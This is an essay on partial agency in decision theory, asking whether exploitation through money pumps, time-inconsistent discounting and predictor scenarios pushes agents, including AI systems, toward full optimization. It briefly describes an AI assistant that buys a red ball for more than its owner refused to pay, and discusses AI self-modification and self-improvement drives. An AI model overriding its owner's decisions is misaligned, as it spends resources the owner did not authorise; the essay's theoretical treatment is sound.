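# Does Exploitation Turn Partial Agents into Full Optimizers?

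## Partial agents and how they can be exploited

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. In the simplest picture, it weighs every way its choice could affect what it gets, but real agents seldom do this. A shopper who buys on credit may hardly think about next year's bills, and an economist who forecasts a recession does not usually choose the forecast for its effect on the economy.

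Abram Demski, who writes on agent theory and AI alignment, named this pattern in *Partial Agency* (2019), which describes agents that optimize through some channels of influence and ignore others. A channel is any route by which an agent's choices affect what it gets. A full agent, or full optimizer, would take every channel into account when choosing.

Others can sometimes make money from what an agent ignores. Philosophers and economists have long used such cases to argue about which preferences are rational. Whether the losses also change the agent is a separate and less settled question.

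### A predictor, a driver and an impatient agent

A system that learns to predict changes its beliefs when they disagree with the world. In principle, it could also reduce the disagreement by changing the world. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that makes the forecast true, and a slightly worse answer today might make tomorrow's questions easier. Demski argues that an ordinary predictor has little tendency to do such things, so in terms of accuracy it is "leaving money on the table". People want it that way, because they don't need a forecaster that raises its score by making the world easier to forecast.

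In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first wins 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither wins or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. A driver who takes the other's habits as fixed finds the two moves equally good only when the other goes straight one time in ten. If both drivers reason this way, they can settle at that rate, and each then loses 0.1 per round on average. But if the second driver knows how often the first goes straight and responds to it, the second driver's best reply to any rate above one in ten is to swerve. The first driver could then win 1 every round by always going straight.

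The first driver ignores how its own strategy affects the other driver's. Its payoff is u(x, r(x)), where x is its strategy and r(x) is how others respond once they anticipate x. A small change in x changes the payoff by ∂u/∂x + (∂u/∂r)·r′(x) per unit of x, but the partial agent acts on ∂u/∂x alone. Machine-learning engineers sometimes do this on purpose with a "stop-gradient", which blocks part of the signal that would otherwise adjust a neural network. Demski borrows the term for the whole phenomenon.

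An agent that discounts the future steeply is partial in a more familiar way, because it gives little weight to the later effects of its choices. The limit of no discounting, which one might expect to be full agency, is not always well defined, since two endless streams of reward can both add up to infinity and their totals then can't be used to rank them. This is one of Demski's reasons for suspecting that full agency is an ideal no agent quite reaches. Demski also admits that the line between partial and full is crude, and that it might be odd to call an agent partial merely because it is impatient.

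### Weights, models and training signals

The oddity disappears once we consider how an agent comes to ignore a channel. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI systems, gives a simple example in which an agent can press a button. Pressing it brings a reward of +1 in the current episode (round of activity) and −10 in the next.

One agent presses the button because it gives the next episode's reward no weight, even though it knows about the −10. Another presses because its model of the world contains no link between the button and the next episode, and it stops if someone tells it about the link. An agent may also press because its training signal counted the +1 for each press but never counted the −10. Such training is a reason to expect presses, but it leaves open what the agent wants and knows. *Open Problems with Myopia* accordingly distinguishes myopic training from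 myopic cognition, and the training environment's reward from the utility the agent pursues.

An agent that gives no weight to the future may still refrain from pressing, because it treats its own choice as evidence about a choice already made. Suppose it believes that its predecessor in the previous episode reasoned just as it does. If it presses, it can infer that the predecessor pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. The way an agent reasons can therefore make it act as if it cared about effects that its values leave out.

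These differences matter for exploitation because showing an agent its losses through a channel it ignores teaches it something useful if its model was wrong, but nothing it cares about if it gives the channel no weight. If we know only how an agent was trained, we would have to inspect its internals or test it to find out how it would respond. Demski suspects that learning processes produce partial agents by default, which would make this situation common.

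In a later attempt to define myopia, Demski considers an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A *generalized objective* gives each decision n a function fₙ, where fₙ(i) is the weight that decision n puts on reward i. Under absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision serves only its own immediate reward. LessWrong's *Myopia* page describes a myopic AI system as one that optimizes only for the current query and does not try to influence later ones.

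On this account, an objective is myopic if no single function f(i) can replace all the fₙ(i), so that the weight on a reward depends on when the agent is deciding. This definition is best read as ignoring rescaling, since dividing all of one decision's weights by the same positive number changes no choice. Otherwise it would wrongly include an agent that keeps a fixed fraction c of a reward's value for each day of waiting. That agent's weights, fₙ(i) = cⁱ⁻ⁿ, depend on n, but they equal cⁱ divided by cⁿ, so using f(i) = cⁱ for every decision leads to the same choices. Read this way, the definition tests for *dynamic consistency*, which means that the agent will later want to make the choices it now wants its later self to make.

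The formula doesn't cover everything the predictor ignores. A self-fulfilling forecast scores well on the question it answers, so an absolutely myopic predictor has good reason to choose one. Demski offers a looser definition that covers this case too, on which a myopic agent refuses certain Pareto improvements, meaning changes that raise its reward at some moment without lowering it at any other. An agent that took every such improvement would behave as if it had one set of weights f(i) throughout. Demski finds this definition broad but unsatisfying because it describes a myopic agent only by what it fails to do.

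### Sure losses, expected losses and forgone gains

The predictor and the driver in Chicken both do worse than they could, even if no one is taking anything from them. Their loss is a *forgone gain*. It does not appear in the agent's accounts, and an agent can keep forgoing it indefinitely without noticing.

Exploitation requires another party who uses the agent's own choices to impose a loss the agent could have avoided by declining. The loss may be *sure*, leaving the agent worse off whatever happens, or only *expected*, meaning that the agent loses on average. For example, someone who pays 6 for a ticket that returns 10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, loses 1 on average but may still come out 4 ahead. Sure losses are harder to explain away because the agent cannot blame them on bad luck.

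The game of Chicken shows that the boundaries between the categories can be unclear. A driver who takes the opponent's habits as fixed will swerve every time against an opponent who always goes straight, and lose 1 per round. Whether that is exploitation depends on whether the driver could have declined to play.

Theorists usually measure such losses against expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome o a number u(o), its utility, and ranks options by the probability-weighted average Σ p(o)u(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four axioms behind it. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly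 as good as B. Independence requires that mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third option does not change their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives an example in which an agent violates transitivity. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each step up. Starting with C and 100 dollars, Alex trades for B, then for A, then for C again, and ends up with the same kind of computer and 97 dollars. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms one by one with arguments of this type.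 He finds compelling arguments for all of them except continuity, for which the best available argument uses only an almost-money pump.

An agent can obey the four axioms and still not be a full optimizer. The driver in Chicken, for example, can maximize expected utility while treating the other driver's strategy as fixed. The axioms, as stated, also constrain an agent's preferences only at one moment, so they don't require Monday's preferences to agree with Tuesday's.

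### Two trades, ten days apart

An agent might halve the value of every payoff that is not immediate, so that a payoff today counts in full and a payoff tomorrow or next month counts for half. In the notation above, fₙ(n) = 1 and fₙ(i) = ½ for every later i, up to some final day. On any given day, the agent's preferences follow a weighted sum of payoffs and break none of the four axioms.

The agent holds a claim to 10 on day 10. For a fee of 1, a trader offers to swap this for a claim to 15 on day 11. On day 10, the trader offers to swap the claims back for another fee of 1.

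| Day | What the agent holds | Worth to it that day | What the trader offers | Worth to it after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 on day 10 | 5 | 15 on day 11 | 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 |
| 10 | 15 on day 11 | 7.5 | 10 at once | 10 − 1 = 9 |

On day 0 both payoffs lie in the future, so the agent values each at half. Swapping the smaller for the larger then looks like a gain of 2.5, and the agent pays a fee of 1 to do it. By day 10 the smaller payoff is immediate and counts in full, while the larger still counts for half, so the agent pays another 1 to swap back. It ends up with 8 instead of 10, and the trader has collected 2 without having to give up either payoff.

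The agent paid 1 on day 0 and received 9 on day 10. If it had declined both offers, it would have paid nothing and received 10. Declining is better on both days, so it is a Pareto improvement of the kind Demski has in mind. The agent therefore did worse than it could have on any weighting that gives both dates some value.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through a smoother version. The agent also halves the value of anything that is not immediate, but it values each extra unit of consumption on the same day less than the one before. It starts with consumption of 3, 2 and 1 on three successive days. A lone trader first offers it about 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, and the next day offers it 1.84 and 0.92 in exchange for the last two amounts. The agent accepts both trades and ends with less on every day than it started with.

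Impatience alone would not produce this. An agent that keeps 90 per cent of a payoff's value for each day of waiting compares 10 with 13.5 on day 10. On day 0 both amounts are smaller by the same factor, so it prefers the 15 both times. An agent that keeps only 60 per cent compares 10 with 9 and prefers the 10 both times. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, explains that discounting by a constant proportion keeps preferences consistent, whereas other curves generally cross as time passes, which a trader can exploit. Ainslie proposes that people and animals discount along a hyperbolic curve, on which a payoff V after a delay D is worth V/(1 + kD). With k = 1 and time in days, the 10 is worth 0.91 and the 15 is worth 1.25 on day 0, but on day 10 they are worth 10 and 7.5. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* points out that such discounting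 is not the same as being very impatient. It arises because the agent measures delay from a present that keeps moving.

So Demski's remark that a patient agent can pump money out of a steep discounter needs a qualification. A very impatient but consistent agent may sell a payment of 100 tomorrow for 51 today, and a patient trader will buy it. The trader thinks the agent has lost money, but the agent considers it a good trade and never pays to reverse it.

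The pump also depends on what the agent expects its future preferences to be. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *naive* agents, who believe that their future selves will share their present preferences, from *sophisticated* agents, who know that they won't. Their example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people are apt to put the work off.

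A sophisticated version of the halving agent sees on day 0 that it would accept the second swap. Buying the first swap therefore means paying 1 now and getting 9 on day 10, which is worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Keeping the original claim is worth 5, so the agent refuses and the trader gets nothing. In Laibson's calculation, the trader's best offer to a sophisticated agent also leaves it with the 3, 2 and 1 it started with.

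The sure loss therefore required two kinds of partiality together. The agent gave later payoffs half weight, and it ignored its own later choice when predicting what the first trade would lead to. An agent with foresight corrects that prediction but still gives later payoffs half weight. This affects how much the money pump proves, because Gustafsson requires that an exploiter not use any knowledge the agent lacks. A trader who can predict the agent's day-10 preferences better than the agent can is profiting from the agent's ignorance of itself, and that ignorance need not be irrational.

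Foresight spares the agent a sure loss but makes it forgo a gain. On day 0 the agent still prefers the 15, but it ends up with the 10 because it cannot trust itself to wait. It would pay up to 2.5, the difference between 7.5 and 5, for a binding contract that delivered the 15 with no way to swap back. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, identifies this motive for constraining one's own future choices as a general consequence of inconsistent discounting. The naive agent would pay nothing extra for the binding clause, since it expects to wait anyway. Among people the motive looks weak. Reviewing experiments, Laibson (2015) reports that usually only a minority of subjects choose to restrict their future choices, and that they rarely agree to pay much to do so.

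### What the agent might do next

Suppose the naive agent has lost 2 and the trader will return with another pair of offers. The agent might respond by making the relative weights it gives to future days the same no matter which day it decides. This would block every trade that depends on this kind of reversal. The agent would be closer to full optimization but not there yet, because an agent with consistent weights can still play Chicken as if nobody anticipated its strategy.

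The agent might instead adopt a *narrow patch*, a change that stops one kind of exploitation and leaves the rest of its decision-making alone. It could refuse to deal with this trader, or refuse any trade that reverses one it has already paid for. The binding contract is also a narrow patch, because the agent that buys it still gives half weight to everything that is not immediate and will still put off the next unpleasant job.

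The agent may also not change at all. It may never connect the two fees, or may find 2 too little to bother about, so it pays again each time the trader calls.

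## The case that exploitation pushes agents toward full optimization

An agent that pays the same trader at every visit grows steadily poorer. Several writers on AI have argued that a capable agent would put a stop to this, and that in doing so it would change much more than its dealings with one trader. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Ignoring a channel costs an agent something. The agent forgoes gains it could have had through the channel, and anyone who understands the channel may be able to use it to make the agent lose.
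2. A capable enough agent notices the cost. If it doesn't, its makers may notice and rebuild it, or agents without the weakness may displace it.
3. A narrow patch stops one trick and leaves the rest of the channel open. The remedy that works against every future exploiter is to take the channel into account when choosing.
4. Agents therefore tend to lose their partiality, one channel after another, so partial agency is unstable.

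The steps come from different people, who held them with different degrees of confidence. Most of them were defending a narrower claim than step 4, that capable agents will come to maximize expected utility. An agent can maximize expected utility and remain partial, like the driver in Chicken.

### Omohundro's self-improving machines

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, to represent their goals as utility functions and to act more and more like the rational agents of economics. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

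Earlier theorists derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from axioms. In a 2007 talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro says that an AI with a complicated origin need not obey anyone's list of axioms, and that it is more convincing to show what an agent loses by disobeying them. These losses come from what Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, situations in which an agent uses up resources, such as time or energy, and gets nothing it values in return.

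The talk includes a story about a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Omohundro says that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have outbred the ones that attacked. But natural selection improves behaviour only in situations that actually occur, so it had not removed this weakness.

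*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) extends the point to markets. Other traders have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it. This pushes the agent toward rational behaviour, but only where competitors are exploiting it at the time. A self-improving AI could examine its own design and consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

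This is the main support for step 3, and the condition about expense is important. Omohundro is confident that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" will change in this direction, but less confident about the end point. At a Foresight meeting in November 2007, Omohundro said a fully rational system would have to be able to rate any situation it might meet, even one that overturned its concepts. Omohundro thought no real system was likely to manage this, and called the problem of doing it with limited computing power "the central practical question".

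Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the claim that only expected utility maximizers are safe from exploitation back to Omohundro, and finds a gap in it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and it applies only to agents with complete preferences, meaning agents that can compare any two options. In his Foresight talk, Omohundro defended this requirement by arguing that the system has to choose something. Thornley replies that an agent can choose without comparing. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when a dollar is added to the egg, whereas if they valued the two exactly equally, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. So even if losses push agents toward consistent preferences, a further argument is needed to show that losses also push agents toward complete ones.

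### One price list or a million patches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Whatever apples are worth to her, this is worse than not trading. Yudkowsky calls this series of trades a dominated strategy, because another available strategy would have done strictly better.

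The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3. If Alice had stuck to any single price, at least one of the trades would have looked bad.

Alice could instead adopt a narrow patch and refuse to sell an orange for fewer than 4 apples. A trader could get around this by buying her oranges with plums and then selling her apples for the plums. With four kinds of fruit, there are 20 such circuits, or sequences of swaps that include each kind at most once before returning to the first. With ten kinds, there are more than a million. A consistent list of relative prices protects Alice on every circuit, and for ten kinds of fruit it needs only nine entries. In cases like this, the general remedy is much simpler than the patches it replaces.

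Yudkowsky adds that the remedy leaves open what an agent should value, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. A machine much more intelligent than people might still go in circles in ways they couldn't detect, and so look coherent to them. This suggests that exploiters can push an agent only about as far as their own abilities allow, because the agent loses nothing to them through a weakness they can't find.

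Yudkowsky has also considered agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act only by what it causes. Such an agent can wish today that it will choose one way tomorrow, then choose differently when the time comes. In a comment on this problem, Yudkowsky says that an AI could modify its future self once to do what its past self would have wished, even on problems the past self had never thought about, and he denies that it would handle the problem case by case. One rule would replace many separate fixes, much as the price list does for Alice.

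The repaired agent Yudkowsky describes is not a full optimizer, though. Suppose other parties predict how the agent will choose and treat it accordingly. After the change, the agent takes account of predictions that depend on contact with it since the change, because its past self could still influence those. It still ignores predictions based on earlier information. According to Yudkowsky, the modification leaves the source of the conflict in place and lets the agent's preferences at one moment override its preferences at all the others. A repaired agent can therefore handle problems that nobody foresaw and still ignore part of the channel.

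### Demski's pressure and Demski's doubts

Demski comes closest to accepting the whole argument. *Partial Agency* describes Demski's long-standing assumption that in the long run "all agents want to be full agents", so anyone who tries to build a partial agent is fighting an "immense pressure toward full agency" and will probably fail. The reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to adopt the same means. An extra channel of influence is useful for almost any goal. Demski also wonders how a partial agent could survive, since it seems someone could always do better by using the channels it ignores.

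But Demski presents this as a "historical view" and immediately raises doubts about it. Partial agents are everywhere in nature, which would be strange if the pressure against them were immense. Some partiality also looks necessary to full agency. An agent that wants to steer the world needs accurate beliefs, which it gets by fitting them to the world. If it changed the world to fit its beliefs instead, it would be pursuing accuracy at the expense of the goals it needed the beliefs for.

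In the later attempt to define myopia, Demski conjectures that no learning system can be relied on to learn to take every Pareto improvement, but gives a reason to doubt this. Systems that can modify themselves will often make themselves more consistent over time, so there might be an attractor around full agency, a region from which repeated changes lead toward full agency. If so, it would probably not be hard to set up incentives that push a system into that region.

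Demski offers the attractor only as a possibility. Even if it exists, it might not draw in every agent. An agent that values the distant future slightly too little by its own standards might correct itself repeatedly, but one that gives the future no weight has no such reason to start.

Two readers who commented on *Partial Agency* thought the pressure toward full agency might be stronger than Demski allowed. Evan Hubinger suggested that full agency might be simpler than partial agency, in which case a learning process that favours simple algorithms would tend to find it even without exploitation. Rohin Shah argued that once a model can reason, it can work out what it has been missing, and should move toward full agency if it is trying to maximize some simple function of the universe's whole history. His argument depends largely on that condition, because such a goal already covers the effects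 of the model's choices through every channel, and the model only has to discover them.

### Two routes and their premises

Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the fullest account of how the pressure would reach an agent. It responds to Shah's objection that any behaviour can count as coherent. Grace argues that coherence arguments matter only if they correspond to incentives, which might act on the agent, on the people or processes that produce it, or on its chances in competition with others. Grace works through the first possibility and expects the other two to be similar.

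The argument begins with an agent whose preferences conflict. Grace imagines a software assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its user now pays $6 for evening access only, when $5 would have bought the ordinary membership. The assistant preferred a better membership and a lower price, but it weighed these preferences differently in different comparisons.

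The assistant would rather have the money than nothing, so it has a reason to change the policy that gives the money away. If it can notice the problem, cares about it and can change, it will probably revise its preferences. Grace expects the new preferences to resemble the old ones, with less conflict. An agent that is indifferent to paying anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on 12 than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins. It then wastes less, so it pursues much the same goals more effectively. Coherence therefore makes some kinds of behaviour more likely but doesn't rule any out.

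Grace doesn't know how strong the force is. People have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and social animals may benefit from some hypocrisy. But well-designed computers have done some things far faster than evolution did. Grace also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, and assumes for the sake of argument that it often does.

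That assumption is the premise of the *reflective route*, in which the agent changes itself. The loss has to count as a loss by the agent's own standards, and the agent has to be able and willing to do something about it. The *selection route* instead requires that the loss affect which agents continue, whether or not the agent itself regards it as a loss.

Grace's coloured balls show how an owner can have a reason to change an AI that has no reason to change itself. Suppose an AI always values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and at $10 on other days. Its preferences are odd but don't conflict, so it has no reason to reform. But its owner may refuse to buy a red ball for $13, then come home to find that the AI has paid $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The owner then has a good reason to change or replace it.

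Both premises can fail. People can reflect on their own choices, yet they seldom do what the reflective route predicts. Omohundro cites the self-improvement industry's annual sales, $8 billion at the time of his talk, as a sign that the urge to improve oneself is natural. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, replies that the many people who don't want to improve themselves should then count as evidence against it. Some people deliberately avoid becoming more rational. According to the assessment, financial traders may be the closest humans come to expected utility maximizers, and only at work. That exception fits the exploitation argument fairly well, since traders deal all day with people who profit from their mistakes.

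An AI might also see the loss but decide that repairing itself is too dangerous. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear its more capable successors. This is a stronger objection to Omohundro's general drive to self-improvement than to a modest repair of one channel, because such a repair need not make the agent much more capable.

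The selection route has the weakness that Omohundro saw in the bird example. Selection responds to losses that happen, so on its own it tends to leave agents with defences only against the exploiters they have met.

### An exploiter who keeps looking

Step 3 moves from "the agent loses something to this exploit" to "the agent must take the whole channel into account". Whether that follows depends on what the exploiter does next.

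The halving agent paid to swap its claim to 10 for a claim to 15 and then paid to swap back. Suppose it now refuses any trade that reverses one it has already paid for. If the trader knows only the original trick, the agent loses nothing beyond the 2 it has already lost, and it has no further reason to change how it values the future.

A more inventive trader sells the agent the first swap as before. On day 10, the trader offers 9 in cash for the claim to 15 instead of offering to reverse the swap. The agent values that claim at 7.5, so it accepts. It has paid 1 and received 9, which leaves it with 8, as before. If the agent added a rule against cash offers, the trader could offer something else worth 9.

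If the agent gave days 10 and 11 the same relative weight whenever it decided, all these offers would fail. It would still buy the first swap but then keep the 15, so the trader would have given up an extra 5 for a fee of 1. A general rule of sticking to earlier plans might also work. So the inventive trader gives the agent a reason to prefer a general remedy over a string of narrow ones, but that remedy need not change what the agent values.

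Even then, a general repair has to save the agent more than it uses. Suppose the agent loses 2 units of resources to each new trick before it notices and then spends 1 on a patch, while a general repair takes 20. Losses and patches together come to 18 units for six tricks and 21 for seven, so the general repair is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise face at least seven tricks. An agent that considers each loss separately may never make the repair, because each time it compares a patch for 1 with a repair for 20. It has to count losses that haven't happened yet, which Omohundro expects self-improving systems to do. Selection could produce the same result without foresight, but only if some agents happen to make the repair early and survive long enough to benefit from it. This argument doesn't establish how many such exploiters an agent will meet, and it may meet none.

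In Chicken, a searching exploiter pushes the agent further toward full optimization, because the agent can't defend itself without using the channel it ignores. If the driver has to keep playing an opponent who has learned to always go straight, it can stop the losses only by changing what the opponent expects, for instance by visibly committing to going straight. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar idea, in which an agent deters others by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent, and letting them see it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that in very competitive environments advanced AIs might all converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing how other agents treat them. This would require others to see at least part of the function. It would also mean that competition had changed what the agents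 want as well as how they choose.

But taking the channel into account does not protect the driver against every opponent. If the opponent has already irrevocably committed to going straight, the driver's best reply is still to swerve and lose 1. If both drivers commit at the same moment, they crash and lose 10 each. When the exploiter is also optimizing through the channel, full optimization may be the best an agent can do, but the agent can still lose.

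Exploitation also puts no pressure on an agent in the parts of a channel where exploiters have nothing to gain. For example, a forecaster that never tries to make the world more predictable gives up some accuracy, but no trader can profit from that loss. A rival might outscore it by manipulating events, and a process that selects for accuracy could then favour the rival. That pressure would come from competition, and it would exist even if no one ever exploited the forecaster.

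## The case for narrow patches: a causal decision theorist who loses money to a predictor

The argument for full optimization depends on narrow patches failing, and philosophers have studied one case in enough detail to check whether they fail. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) loses money to a seller who can predict its choices slightly better than chance. There are several ways to stop or reduce the loss, and most leave the agent still ignoring the channel the seller used.

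### Newcomb's problem

The simplest example of the channel is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both brings $1,000 more, whatever probability it assigns to the million being there. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what to expect given that one performs it, and an EDT agent takes one box even if the predictor isn't very accurate. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, calculates the expected values for a predictor that is right 51 per cent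 of the time. For EDT, taking one box is then worth 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000, and taking both is worth 0.49 × $1,001,000 + 0.51 × $1,000 = $491,000.

The CDT agent resembles the driver in Chicken who takes the other driver's habits as fixed. Its way of choosing shapes the prediction, which determines its payoff, but it doesn't take this link into account when it chooses. Causal decision theorists would object to calling the link a channel of influence. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

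Nobody exploits the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. It usually leaves with $1,000 while EDT agents usually leave with a million, so it forgoes a gain, but it never loses money. Nobody could overcharge it for a chance to play, either. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), it may realize that the opaque box will be empty, and then it won't pay more than $1,000.

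### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a CDT agent gives up money when it could have declined and lost nothing. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

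Whichever box the buyer takes is empty three times out of four. On average, it contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and the buyer loses $0.25. An EDT agent declines to buy and loses nothing.

A CDT agent calculates differently because it uses the beliefs it had about the boxes before taking its own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances it gives to the seller having predicted that it would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the chance that she predicted no purchase. A box holds money unless she predicted the agent would buy it, so the chance of money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of ½ or more. The agent therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, and buys one. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and regrets the purchase, though it could have foreseen this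 before buying.

So far the buyer loses money only on average. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if it gets the chance. On Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

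Foresight protected the halving agent from its money pump, but here foresight leads the agent to accept a sure loss. The seller can also meet Gustafsson's condition that an exploiter use no knowledge the agent lacks, because a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to her sealed.

The seller can exploit a CDT agent unless its choices are completely unpredictable. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. With 55 per cent accuracy, she could use $2.10. The buyer then values one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, but loses about 5 cents on average (0.45 × $2.10 − $1). Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the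 buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with a copy of the code can predict it perfectly.

### Patches that keep the causal view

The most obvious defence is to toss a coin. If the seller can't foresee how the coin will land, a buyer that picks a box at random finds money at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. But CDT doesn't make an agent prefer the coin. The agent will consider tossing one only when it finds the two boxes equally good, and even then it won't toss one if it settles ties alphabetically. A permanent extra cent in box 1 may also be enough to break the tie.

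The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she sees it toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent won't do it and goes back to buying the box that looks fuller. Here an inventive exploiter gets around a narrow patch, as we would expect if the argument for full optimization is right.

Other causalists change which beliefs the agent may act on by requiring its choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that the chosen option still looks best once the agent knows it will choose it. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes passes this test, and in the Adversarial Offer no option passes, because a buyer who knows it will take box 1 would rather have box 2, and a buyer who knows it will decline expects to find money in both. An option can pass only if the buyer can randomize unpredictably, and the seller can prevent even that by leaving both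 boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz accepts that no choice here is stable and concludes that a causalist should remain undecided. Something other than a rational choice will then determine what the agent does. If the seller can't foresee the outcome, the buyer profits on average, has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but also takes seriously the view that no option is the rational one. On that view, an agent that expects to buy a box anyway should pay to avoid doing so.

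Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more worrying. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. If the agent expects to keep its box, it thinks the next box is worth $100 more. If it expects to swap, it thinks it is holding the bill and the next box is empty, again a difference of $100. A CDT agent therefore always buys the swap, and if the predictor is perfect, it loses $60 every time. An EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor has in effect given CDT agents worse boxes, as in Newcomb's problem. But a CDT agent that declined the swap would also have broken even, so this reply is a weaker excuse for the loss here than in Newcomb's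 problem.

The sure loss in the Adversarial Offer arises because the agent wants different things on Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday, it could instead follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday, an idea close to resolute choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this modified theory policy-CDT. The agent then never opts out, because opting out costs $0.20, while buying nothing on either day costs nothing, whatever the seller predicted.

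The patch removes the sure loss, but the agent still loses money on average. By Monday the seller has already made her prediction, so a plan to buy one of the boxes looks worth $0.50 or more to the agent, just as it would on Tuesday. The agent adopts that plan and loses $0.25 on average, slightly more than the $0.20 it used to pay.

If the agent followed the plan it would have made before Sunday, it would buy nothing, because that plan could still have influenced the prediction. But it is hard to say in general how far back the plan should go. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the plan dates from before the first decision in the series, the agent takes one box on Saturday, but only because the peppermint decision came before Friday's examination.

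Choosing a whole plan can even leave a causal decision theorist with less money than making each choice separately. Schwarz gives an example in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. There is an empty clear box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can take the opaque box, take both boxes or let a coin decide. It then has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, an agent that makes the choices one at a time takes only the opaque box, bets that the prediction was right and gets $125.

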